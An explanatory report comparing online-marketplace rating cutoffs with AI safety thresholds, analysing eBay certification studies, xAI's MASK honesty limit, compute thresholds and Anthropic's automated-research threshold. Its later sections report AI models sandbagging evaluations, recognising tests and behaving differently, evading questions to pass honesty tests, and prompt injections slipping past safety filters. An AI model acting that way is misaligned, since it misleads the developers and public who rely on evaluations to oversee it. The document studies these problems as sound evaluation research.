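| Uber, Minneapolis–St Paul | Rating of 4.5 | Driver's average | Warning, suspension and a course, then removal |

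A removal cutoff is closer to an AI safety threshold than a badge cutoff is, because falling below it can stop someone from operating. Removal rules are less automatic than their precise cutoffs suggest. DoorDash says it "may" deactivate an account, and Uber gives drivers several trips to raise their ratings after they take a course.

DoorDash also discards ratings below five stars when the cause was outside the courier's control, such as a long wait at the restaurant or extreme weather. This is fair to couriers, but it requires DoorDash to decide which bad ratings count. An AI developer that discards a test result as flawed makes a similar decision, but about its own score rather than someone else's.

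### What a badge is worth

Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared certified and uncertified sellers within groups of near-identical listings on eBay's UK site, so differences between the goods could explain little of any difference in demand. Comparing all badged sellers with all others would overstate the value of a badge if badged sellers also offer better goods.

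Elfenbein and colleagues found that the badge raised demand most in categories with few other certified sellers, in more competitive markets, and for sellers with short records. This makes sense if buyers use the badge to tell sellers apart. The badge can't help them do that when almost every seller has it, and they need it less when a seller has a long history.

*Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) summarises the UK estimate as equivalent to a 7 percent increase in what buyers would pay, and cites a 2016 estimate that the badge raised sale prices on eBay's US site by 3 percent. At 3 percent, a seller with annual sales of $1,000 would gain about $30 a year and one with $100,000 would gain $3,000, so large sellers have far more reason to pursue the badge.

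Besides the higher prices that came with the badge, eBay gave Top Rated sellers 20 percent off their commission and higher placement in search results when the badge began in 2009. By the mid-2010s, the discount was 10 percent and applied only to listings that displayed the badge, for which sellers had to offer fast handling and easy returns. Buyers could see the badge on the search page but not the ratings, and less than 1 percent of them ever opened a seller's profile to look at the detailed scores. Most buyers therefore saw only whether a seller had met the cutoff, much as people who hear that an AI model is below a threshold rarely see how far below.

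### A stricter badge in 2009

Until 2009, eBay's main seller badge was Powerseller. Sellers needed at least 98 percent positive feedback, an average of 4.6 out of 5 on detailed ratings, and 100 items or $1,000 in sales every month for three months. A senior director at eBay later said the company replaced the badge because the programme rewarded volume, sometimes to the detriment of service, and because buyers took the badge to mean that eBay endorsed the seller.

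eBay announced the Top Rated badge in July 2009 and introduced it in September. Sellers now had to meet the Powerseller standard and also limit both low ratings and disputes to two, or to less than 0.5 percent of transactions. The share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10 percent to about 4 percent.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), a draft of a study published in a journal in 2023, models the expected effects of such a change. In the model, some sellers always offer low quality, some always offer high quality, and a third group offers medium quality but can reach high quality through costly effort. Buyers can't see quality, so they pay the average value of what sellers with the same badge status offer.

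Suppose low, medium and high quality are worth $2, $6 and $10 to a buyer. Medium- and high-quality sellers both qualify for a lax badge. If there are equal numbers of each, a badged seller earns $8 and an unbadged seller earns $2. Medium-quality sellers have no reason to try harder, because they would still earn $8 if they did.

Under a strict badge, only high-quality sellers qualify, and the badged price rises to $10. Medium sellers who don't improve join the low-quality group. If that group is now half medium and half low, its price is $4. Low-quality sellers gain $2 because they are now grouped with medium ones, and high-quality sellers gain $2 because they no longer share the badge with medium ones. A medium seller will improve if the effort costs less than $6, the difference between the two new prices. Otherwise, the seller's price drops from $8 to $4. Selling therefore becomes more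 attractive for high- and low-quality sellers and less attractive for medium ones.

To test this, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues used eBay's internal records for about 400 product categories from October 2008 to September 2010. The new rule was the same everywhere but did not affect every category equally. They applied it to the sellers who had a badge in the month before the change and calculated what share would lose it. That share, β, ranged from under 10 percent to as much as 50 percent. They then estimated

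Y = γ · β · Policy + category effect + month effect + error,

where Y is an outcome such as the number of new sellers and Policy is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The category and month effects remove lasting differences between categories and changes common to all of eBay. The coefficient γ therefore shows whether outcomes changed more in the categories that lost more badges.

The researchers needed a better measure of quality than eBay's public score, because the median seller's score was 100 percent positive. They divided the number of positive ratings by the total number of transactions, so a buyer who left no feedback counted against the seller.

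Over the first three months, categories with a 10 percent larger drop in badged sellers attracted 1.2 percent more new sellers. This estimate depends on the method. An earlier draft, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues' *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2018), put it at 3 percent, and the 2019 draft also gives about 3 percent when it estimates β from the actual fall in badges. Under either method, the effect had faded by the second half of the year. The average quality of new sellers also rose by 0.64 percent for the same 10 percent difference, and that increase lasted.

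The evidence for more sellers at both extremes of quality is uneven. The best two tenths of new sellers were significantly better after the change. Estimates for the worst tenths pointed towards lower quality but were not statistically different from zero, and the whole pattern lost significance when the analysis included categories with few new sellers. The American Economic Association's summary of the published study, *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), quotes Hui as saying that a higher bar brings "more entry of very low-quality sellers". The 2019 draft has weaker evidence for that claim than for better sellers at the top.

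Price changes fit the model more closely. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues divided each sale price by the average price of the same product, then compared the three months before the change with the three months after. Adding up their estimates gives these changes:

| Badge before and after | Change, as a share of the product's average price |
|---|---|
| No badge, no badge | +2.7% |
| Badge, badge | +5.4% |
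| Badge, no badge | −0.6% |
| No badge, badge | +8.6% |

Sellers who lost the badge barely lowered their prices, but their prices fell relative to other sellers'. Buyers' gains from trade rose by about 2 percent on average, according to a rough estimate from auctions that compared each winner's top bid with the price paid.

Most existing sellers did not detectably improve in the first six months. Sellers who kept the badge showed no significant change, and neither did those who never had it, who were more than half of the total. Sellers who lost the badge did improve, particularly those who regained it within three months. This last finding is partly built into the comparison, since a seller must improve on the badge's criteria to regain it. It is only partly built in because the study's measure of quality differs from those criteria.

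In 2009 eBay raised the reward along with the cutoff, by cutting fees and promoting Top Rated sellers in search, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a stricter rule from that of a bigger reward. The study also ran the same analysis on earlier dates to check whether the affected categories had already been changing before the new rule, and found nothing significant. But for new sellers, the check one year earlier had a margin of error so wide that it would have missed an effect many times larger than the real one. The check six months earlier was precise enough to be reassuring.

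### From buyers' opinions to tracking data

In 2016, eBay changed what it measured for its Top Rated seller badge. Until then, a Top Rated seller could have defects in no more than 2 percent of transactions. Buyers reported most kinds of defect, through negative or neutral feedback, low ratings for accuracy or delivery time, and claims that an item had not arrived or was not as described. eBay came to see this as unfair because sellers could lose the badge over a courier's delay.

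From February 2016, eBay counted only two kinds of defect: cancellations by the seller, and claims that the seller failed to resolve and eBay judged to be the seller's fault. It cut the defect limit to 0.5 percent and added a separate limit of 5 percent on late deliveries, which it measured mainly with parcel tracking. The new defect limit was a quarter of the old one, but far fewer events counted towards it. eBay said it set the new limit so that roughly as many sellers would qualify as before.

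Hui, Jin and Liu describe this as a move from outputs, which depend partly on luck and on the buyer's mood, to inputs that sellers control. Luck matters most for sellers with few transactions. The table gives the chance that a seller meets a 2 percent limit, if defects occur independently:

| Seller's underlying defect rate | With 100 transactions | With 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (should pass) | 81% | 92% |
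| 3% (should fail) | 42% | 3% |

With 100 transactions, the worse seller passes more than 40% of the time, and the better one fails nearly 20% of the time. An AI developer that runs a dangerous-capability test only a few times has the same problem.

Removing this noise gives sellers more reason to try, because their effort more reliably earns the badge. But they also know more exactly how much effort the badge requires, so those who used to leave a safety margin can drop it.

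Hui, Jin and Liu found signs of both. In the six months after the change, sellers improved on the measures in the new criteria. Sellers who were just below the new cutoff at the time of eBay's announcement improved much more than those just above it. Chance alone does not easily explain this gap, because the two groups started with nearly identical records. They cite a 2020 study by Hunter that found the same aiming at the cutoff on a platform that rounds ratings to the nearest half star. There, a rise from 3.74 to 3.75 adds half a star to the rating customers see.

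In some product categories, buyers often complained about sales that met all of eBay's new standards. Once eBay stopped counting those complaints, sellers in these categories could get the badge more easily, and they improved less than sellers elsewhere. Larger sellers improved more than small ones, and their share of sales grew in the categories with critical buyers.

*When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, Sifat and Alam's summary of the published version with an interview of its authors, reports that buyers were more likely to choose badged listings, and to return to eBay within six months, in categories where eBay's records agreed with customer satisfaction. eBay had not explicitly told buyers about the new criteria, so they apparently worked out what the badge meant from their purchases. The public has no comparable way to learn what an AI safety threshold means, because the harm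 it concerns is rare and may never have happened.

A platform can also add a cutoff instead of moving one. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) uses a field experiment on a large online marketplace to study how the number of certification tiers affects a market. In related work from 2020, Hui, Jin and Liu found that an intermediate tier can help good new sellers who have not yet had time to build a reputation. If an extra tier splits one large reward into two smaller ones, each seller should have less to gain from cheating to cross a cutoff, but more sellers should be close to one. Several AI safety frameworks also have tiers, including OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

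### Gaming, honest effort and the cases between them

Buying reviews is the plainest way to game a rating. The number needed depends on the length of a seller's record. If a seller has n reviews with an average of r, the number of extra five-star reviews required to reach a cutoff c is

x = n(c − r)/(5 − c).

To raise an average of 4.70 to a cutoff of 4.80, a seller needs half as many fake five-star reviews as it has existing reviews. A seller with 20 reviews needs 10 fake ones, while a seller with 500 needs 250. Sellers with short records therefore need the fewest fake reviews, and Elfenbein and colleagues found that certification also helps these sellers most. Requirements such as Airbnb's ten reservations reduce the temptation a little by excluding the shortest records.

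eBay's 2016 criteria made bought reviews much less useful for winning the badge, since praise from a false buyer does not make a parcel arrive on time. The reviews could still improve the seller's public feedback score, which eBay continued to display.

Sellers can also put pressure on real buyers. Until 2008, eBay sellers could answer a bad rating by giving the buyer one. eBay worried that fear of retaliation kept buyers from being honest, so it barred sellers from leaving negative feedback. *Raising the Bar* describes two studies of the change, and both found that buyers' experience improved. One attributed 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to low-quality sellers, who stayed on eBay but sold much less. This is indirect evidence that fear of retaliation had been protecting poor sellers, though it does not show how many of them had threatened anyone.

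Other responses are harder to classify as gaming. Under the 2016 rules, a seller who wants the badge might refund a buyer as soon as a claim arrives, so that the claim never counts as unresolved. The limit on unresolved claims is meant to encourage such refunds, but if the listing was misleading, the refund also keeps that fact out of the seller's record. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the metric is meant to measure buyer satisfaction or the accuracy of listings.

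A DoorDash courier close to the 90 percent completion limit can also decline any order that looks likely to go wrong, because DoorDash sets no minimum acceptance rate. The courier's score then improves because the work got easier. DoorDash explicitly permits this, and couriers are independent contractors with a right to refuse work. An AI developer can make a similar choice when it decides which tests a model will take.

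Shipping parcels sooner to meet the late-delivery limit is not gaming, because buyers get the prompt delivery that the metric is meant to encourage. But sellers may neglect whatever eBay stopped measuring, such as the accuracy of their descriptions. Hui, Jin and Liu, in the interview with Sifat and Alam, advise platforms to assume that sellers will aim at the cutoffs and to watch for worse performance on everything else.

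The eBay results are also evidence that not everyone near a published cutoff manipulates it. After the 2009 change, most groups of sellers behaved much as they had before, and those who regained the badge gave buyers more reason to leave positive feedback. Still, neither eBay study was designed to detect falsified ratings. *Raising the Bar* measures quality from buyers' feedback, so a seller who arranged false praise would appear to have improved. The 2016 findings are less vulnerable to this problem because sellers do not write the tracking records.

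### Sellers do not grade themselves

The most transferable finding is that people who just miss a cutoff respond more than people who just meet it. The reward causes this difference regardless of who takes the measurement, so it should apply to AI developers too.

Estimates of how strongly eBay sellers respond to rating cutoffs can't be used to infer how often AI developers understate their models' capabilities, because capability scores are easier to change. A seller generally has to ship parcels faster to improve a delivery record, and has to please, pressure or impersonate buyers to change a rating. A developer can lower a capability score by spending less time on elicitation.

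The method Hui, Saeedi and colleagues used doesn't transfer to AI thresholds either. They could compare about 400 categories because one company imposed the same rule on all of them on the same day and gave researchers its private records. AI developers write their own thresholds and change them at different times, usually along with the tests. If a developer's reported scores fell after it revised a threshold, researchers would have no group of similar developers under the old threshold to compare it with.

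Kleven and Waseem's study of how Pakistani taxpayers respond to cutoffs comes closer to self-measurement than any of the marketplace research. The self-employed, who mostly reported their own income, moved below a cutoff more often than wage earners, whose employers also reported their pay. Part of that difference may reflect real changes in income rather than misreporting, since people who work for themselves can more easily choose to earn less.

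## Staying below a safety threshold

A capability score is too low when the released model can do more than the test result suggests. Testers may fail to elicit the model's full capability, use a test that omits the dangerous step, or test a different version from the one released to users. A developer may train the model to score low on the test alone, or the model may underperform without anyone telling it to. Most of these can happen without anyone wanting a low score, so the score alone is weak evidence of motive.

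### Tests that miss what a model can do

Testers decide how to elicit a model's abilities, and a shortage of time or money is enough to make them do it less thoroughly. One costly method is to have the model attempt a task many times and take its most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time and its attempts are independent. A majority vote over 101 attempts is then right about 98 percent of the time, so a tester who pays for only one attempt will report a much weaker model.

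METR raised this problem about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had written a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. The report argued that Opus 4 often makes clear errors on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, such as a vote over 1,000 attempts. Anthropic had published no results from a setup that costly, and METR did not test one either. METR called the issue minor because few people would pay for such a setup and hour-long tasks are still far below what serious sabotage would require. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

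Whoever designs or selects a test can also leave out the dangerous step. CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, measures whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working attacks from flaws that people have already found. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a score of 79.7 percent for Grok 4.6. OpenAI's Critical level concerns finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and a CyberGym score is only indirect evidence of that ability.

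The biology tests in xAI's report on Grok 4.20 have a similar gap, since they use written questions and no laboratory work. xAI reported a score of 54 percent on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with a human baseline of 22 percent. Such a test can understate the risk if the model is good at a practical step that no question covers, or overstate it if the model answers well but can't guide a novice through real work.

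Tests of safeguards can also leave out attempts to defeat them. xAI set a limit of 5 percent on the share of restricted biology and chemistry queries its model answers, but did not specify whether the queries came with such attempts. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter that screens users' requests missed 3 percent of direct biology queries, but 20 percent of those that came with a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a system's instructions. These rates fall on either side of 5 percent, but they don't show whether xAI met its limit, because the model might still refuse a query that gets past the filter.

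### Tests of a different version

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers may have to use an earlier copy. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) states that xAI measured dangerous capabilities on a "near-release checkpoint", a copy saved late in training, but tested honesty and refusals on the final version. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside testers an early snapshot.

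Grok 4.20 also came in single-agent and multi-agent modes, but xAI reported its tests of dangerous capabilities only for the single agent. If the agents are better at biology or hacking when they work together, the published scores understate the capabilities of a product that users could get. xAI disclosed this choice, but readers can't tell from its report how large any gap is.

An ordinary mistake can have the same effect. The Grok 4.1 card corrected earlier tests of how often xAI's models answered harmful requests. Those tests were supposed to cover several languages, but xAI had run only the English prompts. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of the requests, depending on the mode. xAI found and reported the error itself, so it probably wasn't trying to hide anything.

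### Training against the test and sandbagging

A developer that trains a model against a measured behaviour usually wants the behaviour to stop, but the model may learn to avoid it only in situations that resemble the training. When xAI trained Grok 4.20, a language model judged how serious an undesirable behaviour was, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. It applied some of these penalties in environments built to provoke the behaviour. The closer such an environment is to the later test, the less evidence a good test result provides about behaviour elsewhere.

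A model can itself sandbag, doing worse on a test when a good result would have certain consequences. Training can leave it with this tendency without the model having anything like a human plan. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that several leading models scored lower on a test when material they had been given implied that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. Apollo built the situation to see whether this could happen, so the finding does not show how often it happens in a developer's own tests.

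Anthropic offered two reasons to doubt that Opus 4 was sandbagging. First, it had trained the model hard for reliable performance, which should make deliberate failure difficult. Second, a model with hidden aims would gain little by looking weak, because people give weak models less work and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR raised an objection to each, though it considered both minor. The training might have concentrated on short tasks and left room for underperformance on long ones, and a misaligned model might benefit if researchers underestimated it or misread the trend while it waited for a better opportunity. Neither side had direct evidence. Capability thresholds do weaken Anthropic's second argument, since a high score on a threshold test brings more restrictions.

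### How often models recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if the test differs in some way from ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the International AI Safety Report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

xAI measured how often its models stated, during an automated audit of their behaviour, that they might be in a test. The rate was 10 percent for Grok 4, 8 percent for Grok 4.1 and 9 percent for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. These are minimum figures, because xAI could not rule out awareness that a model never put into words. METR's review of the Opus 4 report gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR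 did not think this applied to simple reasoning, such as recognising an evaluation.

Even modest awareness can matter near a threshold. Suppose a model lies in a share r of ordinary cases, recognises a share a of the test questions, and never lies in those. Its measured rate is then

r × (1 − a).

If the true rate is 60 percent, awareness of 9 percent of the questions lowers the measured rate to 54.6 percent. Awareness of 20 percent lowers it to 48 percent, which would satisfy a limit of 50 percent.

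In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested 11 reasoning models from six families on more than 1,000 generated scenarios. They banned words such as "test" and "benchmark" from the prompts to make the tests harder to recognise. They then scored the answers and the written reasoning separately for seven kinds of risky behaviour, including deception and the gaming of evaluations. The detected rate of such behaviour ranged from 14.45 to 72.72 percent across models, and newer generations did much better than older ones. The researchers suggest that the newer models may increasingly recognise an evaluation and adapt to it. The newer models may also simply behave better, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

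### xAI's limit of one lie in two

xAI's limit on MASK, the test of lying under pressure, is the best public example of these problems because it had a number and xAI published results against it. The table adds figures from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of models.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
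| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | "MASK-Rectified" |

The last two rows are not comparable with the rest. xAI changed the questions for Grok 4.20, and by Grok 4.6 it had also changed the scoring rule so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying.

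The limit was supposed to keep the risk of losing control of a model acceptable. The main objection in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* is that the most worrying kind of model, one that pursues hidden goals, would act honestly in tests so that people would trust and deploy it. A low MASK score can't distinguish such a model from an honest one. MASK also tests whether a model will say false things when its instructions push it to, which is a different matter from loss of control. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A false answer there puts obedience before honesty, but it is poor evidence about whether the model would resist being shut down.

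The mammoth question is also easy to recognise as a test. In its December 2025 framework, xAI conceded that a system may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it recognises the testing environment, but kept the MASK limit.

A model could pass without becoming safer, for example by evading questions, since MASK counts only explicit lies. According to the same critique, Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63 percent of cases, was honest in 14 percent, and evaded or gave some other response in 23 percent. If it had evaded instead of lying in another 14 percent of cases, its dishonesty rate would have been 49 percent, and it would have passed without being honest any more often.

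A model can also score below the threshold because its beliefs are inconsistent. According to xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, an answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. For example, a hypothetical model that has consistent beliefs on 900 of 1,000 questions and lies on 60 percent of those would score 54 percent and fail. If it had consistent beliefs on only 800 questions and still lied on 60 percent of those, it would score 48 percent and pass.

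Grok 4.20 may be a real case of a model that scored better without being safer. xAI thought the improvement on MASK was possibly due to the model following instructions better, which it reported had also made the model more vulnerable to instructions that encourage misuse. In the part of the audit that used such instructions, cooperation with misuse rose from 16 percent for Grok 4 to 32 percent for Grok 4.20. In the same audit, the rate at which the model acted against xAI fell from 12 to 4 percent. The safety results were therefore mixed, but the MASK score alone would have shown only an improvement. Even that improvement is uncertain, because the two models may not have taken the same test. The 43 percent given for Grok 4 is identical to the figure in the earlier card, which used the original questions.

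Grok 4.1 could easily have scored 49 percent without any tuning, since Grok 4 had scored 43 percent. The score looks suspicious because a developer who manipulates a score has no reason to go further than the threshold. But with 1,000 questions, chance alone gives a margin of about 3 percentage points either way, so the model's underlying rate of lying in such situations could be slightly above or below one half. A developer determined to pass would probably have wanted a lower score. xAI says its honesty training reduced lying, but the finished model still scored worse than Grok 4.

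Grok 4 Fast stayed within xAI's limit with reasoning on but exceeded it with reasoning off. The one-sentence limit did not specify which mode counted. On a strict reading, it would apply to every mode that users can choose, and xAI would have exceeded it with this model as well as with Grok Code Fast 1.

A crude public number is still useful because outsiders can check it. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, an outside critic needed only the framework and the model card to identify the breach. Few other thresholds allow this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, compared the frameworks available in 2025 and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds did not map clearly to specific tests. MASK is also public, so outsiders can run it, but a developer can train on it just as easily.

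A failing score can be informative even when a passing one is not. A model that lies in 72 percent of cases under mild pressure is a poor choice for work that depends on its honest reports, whatever MASK leaves out. The limit would have been reasonable as one of several minimum conditions, and xAI did promise to add more, but it was a bad safety threshold because xAI used it as the only numerical criterion for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute also noted that xAI did not tie the number to any particular threat or safeguard. xAI dropped the limit in its June 2026 framework and now relies on unnamed benchmarks and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The card for Grok 4.6 places the model below the framework's thresholds for dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, but readers cannot check this because the framework gives no numbers for those thresholds.

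### Who has to prove what

The effect of an uncertain test depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under one rule, the developer acts when tests show that a model has crossed the threshold. Under the other, it acts unless tests rule out a crossing. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and the testers give an honest range for the model's true ability:

| Test | Score | Range | Act when a crossing is shown | Act unless a crossing is ruled out |
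|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | 42–48 | No | No |
| Ordinary | 45 | 35–55 | No | Yes |
| Hurried | 40 | 20–60 | No | Yes |

The developer loses nothing by running the hurried test under the first rule. Under the second, only the careful test exempts it from the safeguards, so it has a reason to pay for better elicitation. Marketplaces already put the burden of proof on the party that benefits. For example, a new Airbnb host with two excellent reviews does not become a Superhost, because missing evidence counts against the host.

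Anthropic applied the second rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These included tighter security and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for such help, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It did rule out the next level up. METR saw some of the internal evidence behind that decision, on the autonomy threshold.

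OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology despite having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, though critics disputed whether it applied the safeguards it had promised.

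These decisions are evidence against the idea that developers always game their tests to stay below a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI could have called these models "not shown to be dangerous", and the safeguards had drawbacks, since filters also block some legitimate biologists. The developers may have been able to accept these drawbacks because they had prepared the safeguards beforehand.

Precaution also has weaknesses. The developer decides what counts as ruling out a crossing, and a falsely narrow range defeats this rule as easily as the other. Once the safeguards are on, the developer also has less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold. The public can then be left with a series of models that "might" be dangerous, without learning which ones are. xAI reasoned differently about Grok 4.20. It did not believe that the model substantially increased the risk, because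 its hacking score was no higher than those of the best existing models. Comparing a model with its rivals doesn't show whether all of them are too capable.

### Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have avoided much of this uncertainty by basing thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as one multiplication). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

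A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which it trains. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10^24 operations, 10 percent below the European threshold.

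The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second run for 26 days at 40 percent of that speed, the total is again about 9 × 10^24 operations. At 45 percent, it is slightly above 10^25. An outsider who has to guess this share could therefore put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, while the developer can check its records.

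A model's compute total also depends on what counts as training. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain how to read it, include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run, and the generation of artificial training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If later training adds 15 percent to the invented model's total, the total rises to about 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A developer that counted only the main run would report too low a total under the law, even if its figure for that run was accurate.

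There appears to be no proven case of a developer training a model just under either threshold to avoid it. This is weak evidence that nobody has done so, because developers often keep their totals secret, outside estimates are too rough to detect a gap of 10 percent, and there are too few large models for a statistical test of bunching. However, developers gain less from staying below a threshold than it seems. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it as posing such risk. A leading developer that trained less to escape these duties would also risk a weaker product.

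Deliberately staying under a compute threshold is easy to confuse with efficiency. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computation while it answers. The computation used to answer customers doesn't count toward the training total. A developer might choose these methods to save money, to avoid the law, or both, and the resulting model would be the same. Training compute can be measured more exactly than "meaningful assistance", but it becomes a weaker indicator of danger as these methods improve.

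### Telling gaming from honest uncertainty

Three conditions together can distinguish gaming from an honest error or a hard judgment. First, a better test or another available setting must show that the model behaves differently from the reported result, by enough to change the verdict. Second, the evaluator must have known about this gap when it reported the result. Third, it must have presented the lower figure without disclosing the gap. If the model itself is suspected of gaming, the last two conditions don't fit, and the question is whether its score changes when the consequences of that score change.

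| Case | Gap that changes the verdict | Known but undisclosed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 on long tasks | No; METR thought a smaller gap plausible | Not shown | Honest uncertainty |
| Grok 4.20 with several agents | Nobody has published a measurement | xAI disclosed which mode it tested | Unresolved |
| Grok 4.1 at 49 percent | None shown | Not shown | Honest uncertainty |
| Grok 4 Fast at 47 and 63 percent | Yes | No; both figures are public | Ambiguous limit, possibly a breach |
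| Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9 percent | None; the reported score already failed | No | Broken commitment |
| Training just under a compute threshold | None shown | Not shown | No known case |
| Apollo's sandbagging experiments | Yes | Scores changed with the consequences | Gaming by the model, in an artificial setting |

Only the sandbagging experiments pass this test. It is demanding, and a developer that withheld its better results would also escape it until an employee, an auditor or a later tester revealed them. A suspicion that fails the test may therefore still be true. For Grok 4.20, one set of biology and hacking tests in multi-agent mode would do much to settle whether the published scores were too low.

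## Anthropic's doubling threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, and an outside evaluator has seen much of the data behind it. This case shows in more detail than any other how a developer decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not believe its newest model had met it.

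### Replacement or acceleration

The threshold covers AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where this could be dangerous, but for now it assesses only AI research. Progress in AI research is easier to measure, and speeding it up could bring every other danger in the policy sooner.

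Anthropic can reach the threshold by replacement or by acceleration. For replacement, the policy defines a cost as competitive if it is within a factor of five of the cost of the research staff.

Acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

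Doubling the pace means making two baseline years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a developer moving at double the pace would make a gain of about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity also does not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power too. If progress grows with the square root of research effort, making every researcher twice as productive would speed up progress by only 41 percent. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace.

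Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, fed that figure into several economic models (Kwa 2026). All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic could be well short of the threshold.

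### What the verdict depends on

Suppose a developer's models now gain 20 points a year on an index of capability. Whether that is a doubling depends on the baseline:

| Baseline period | Points a year | Current pace divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An unusually slow stretch | 8 | 2.5 |
| Long-run average | 10 | 2.0 |
| Fastest sustained run without much help from AI | 12 | 1.67 |

The policy requires using the fastest run as the baseline, which gives 1.67 and does not cross the threshold. But if AI contributed significantly to that run, the run doesn't qualify as a baseline, and a slower period may be used instead. Someone therefore has to decide when AI's contribution became significant.

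The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR later estimated 1.9, and explained that its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The policy does not limit the comparison to released models, so the higher figure seems closer to its meaning, but outsiders cannot reproduce it because they have no access to the unreleased models.

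Attribution to AI can change the verdict even more. Let R be the current pace divided by the old pace, and let s be the share of the increase that is due to AI. If the causes simply add up, the pace without AI would be 1 + (1 − s)(R − 1) times the old one. The ratio between the actual pace and the pace without AI is then

R ÷ [1 + (1 − s)(R − 1)].

| Current pace divided by old pace (R) | AI explains all of the increase | AI explains 80% | AI explains 50% |
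|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2.8 | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.47 |

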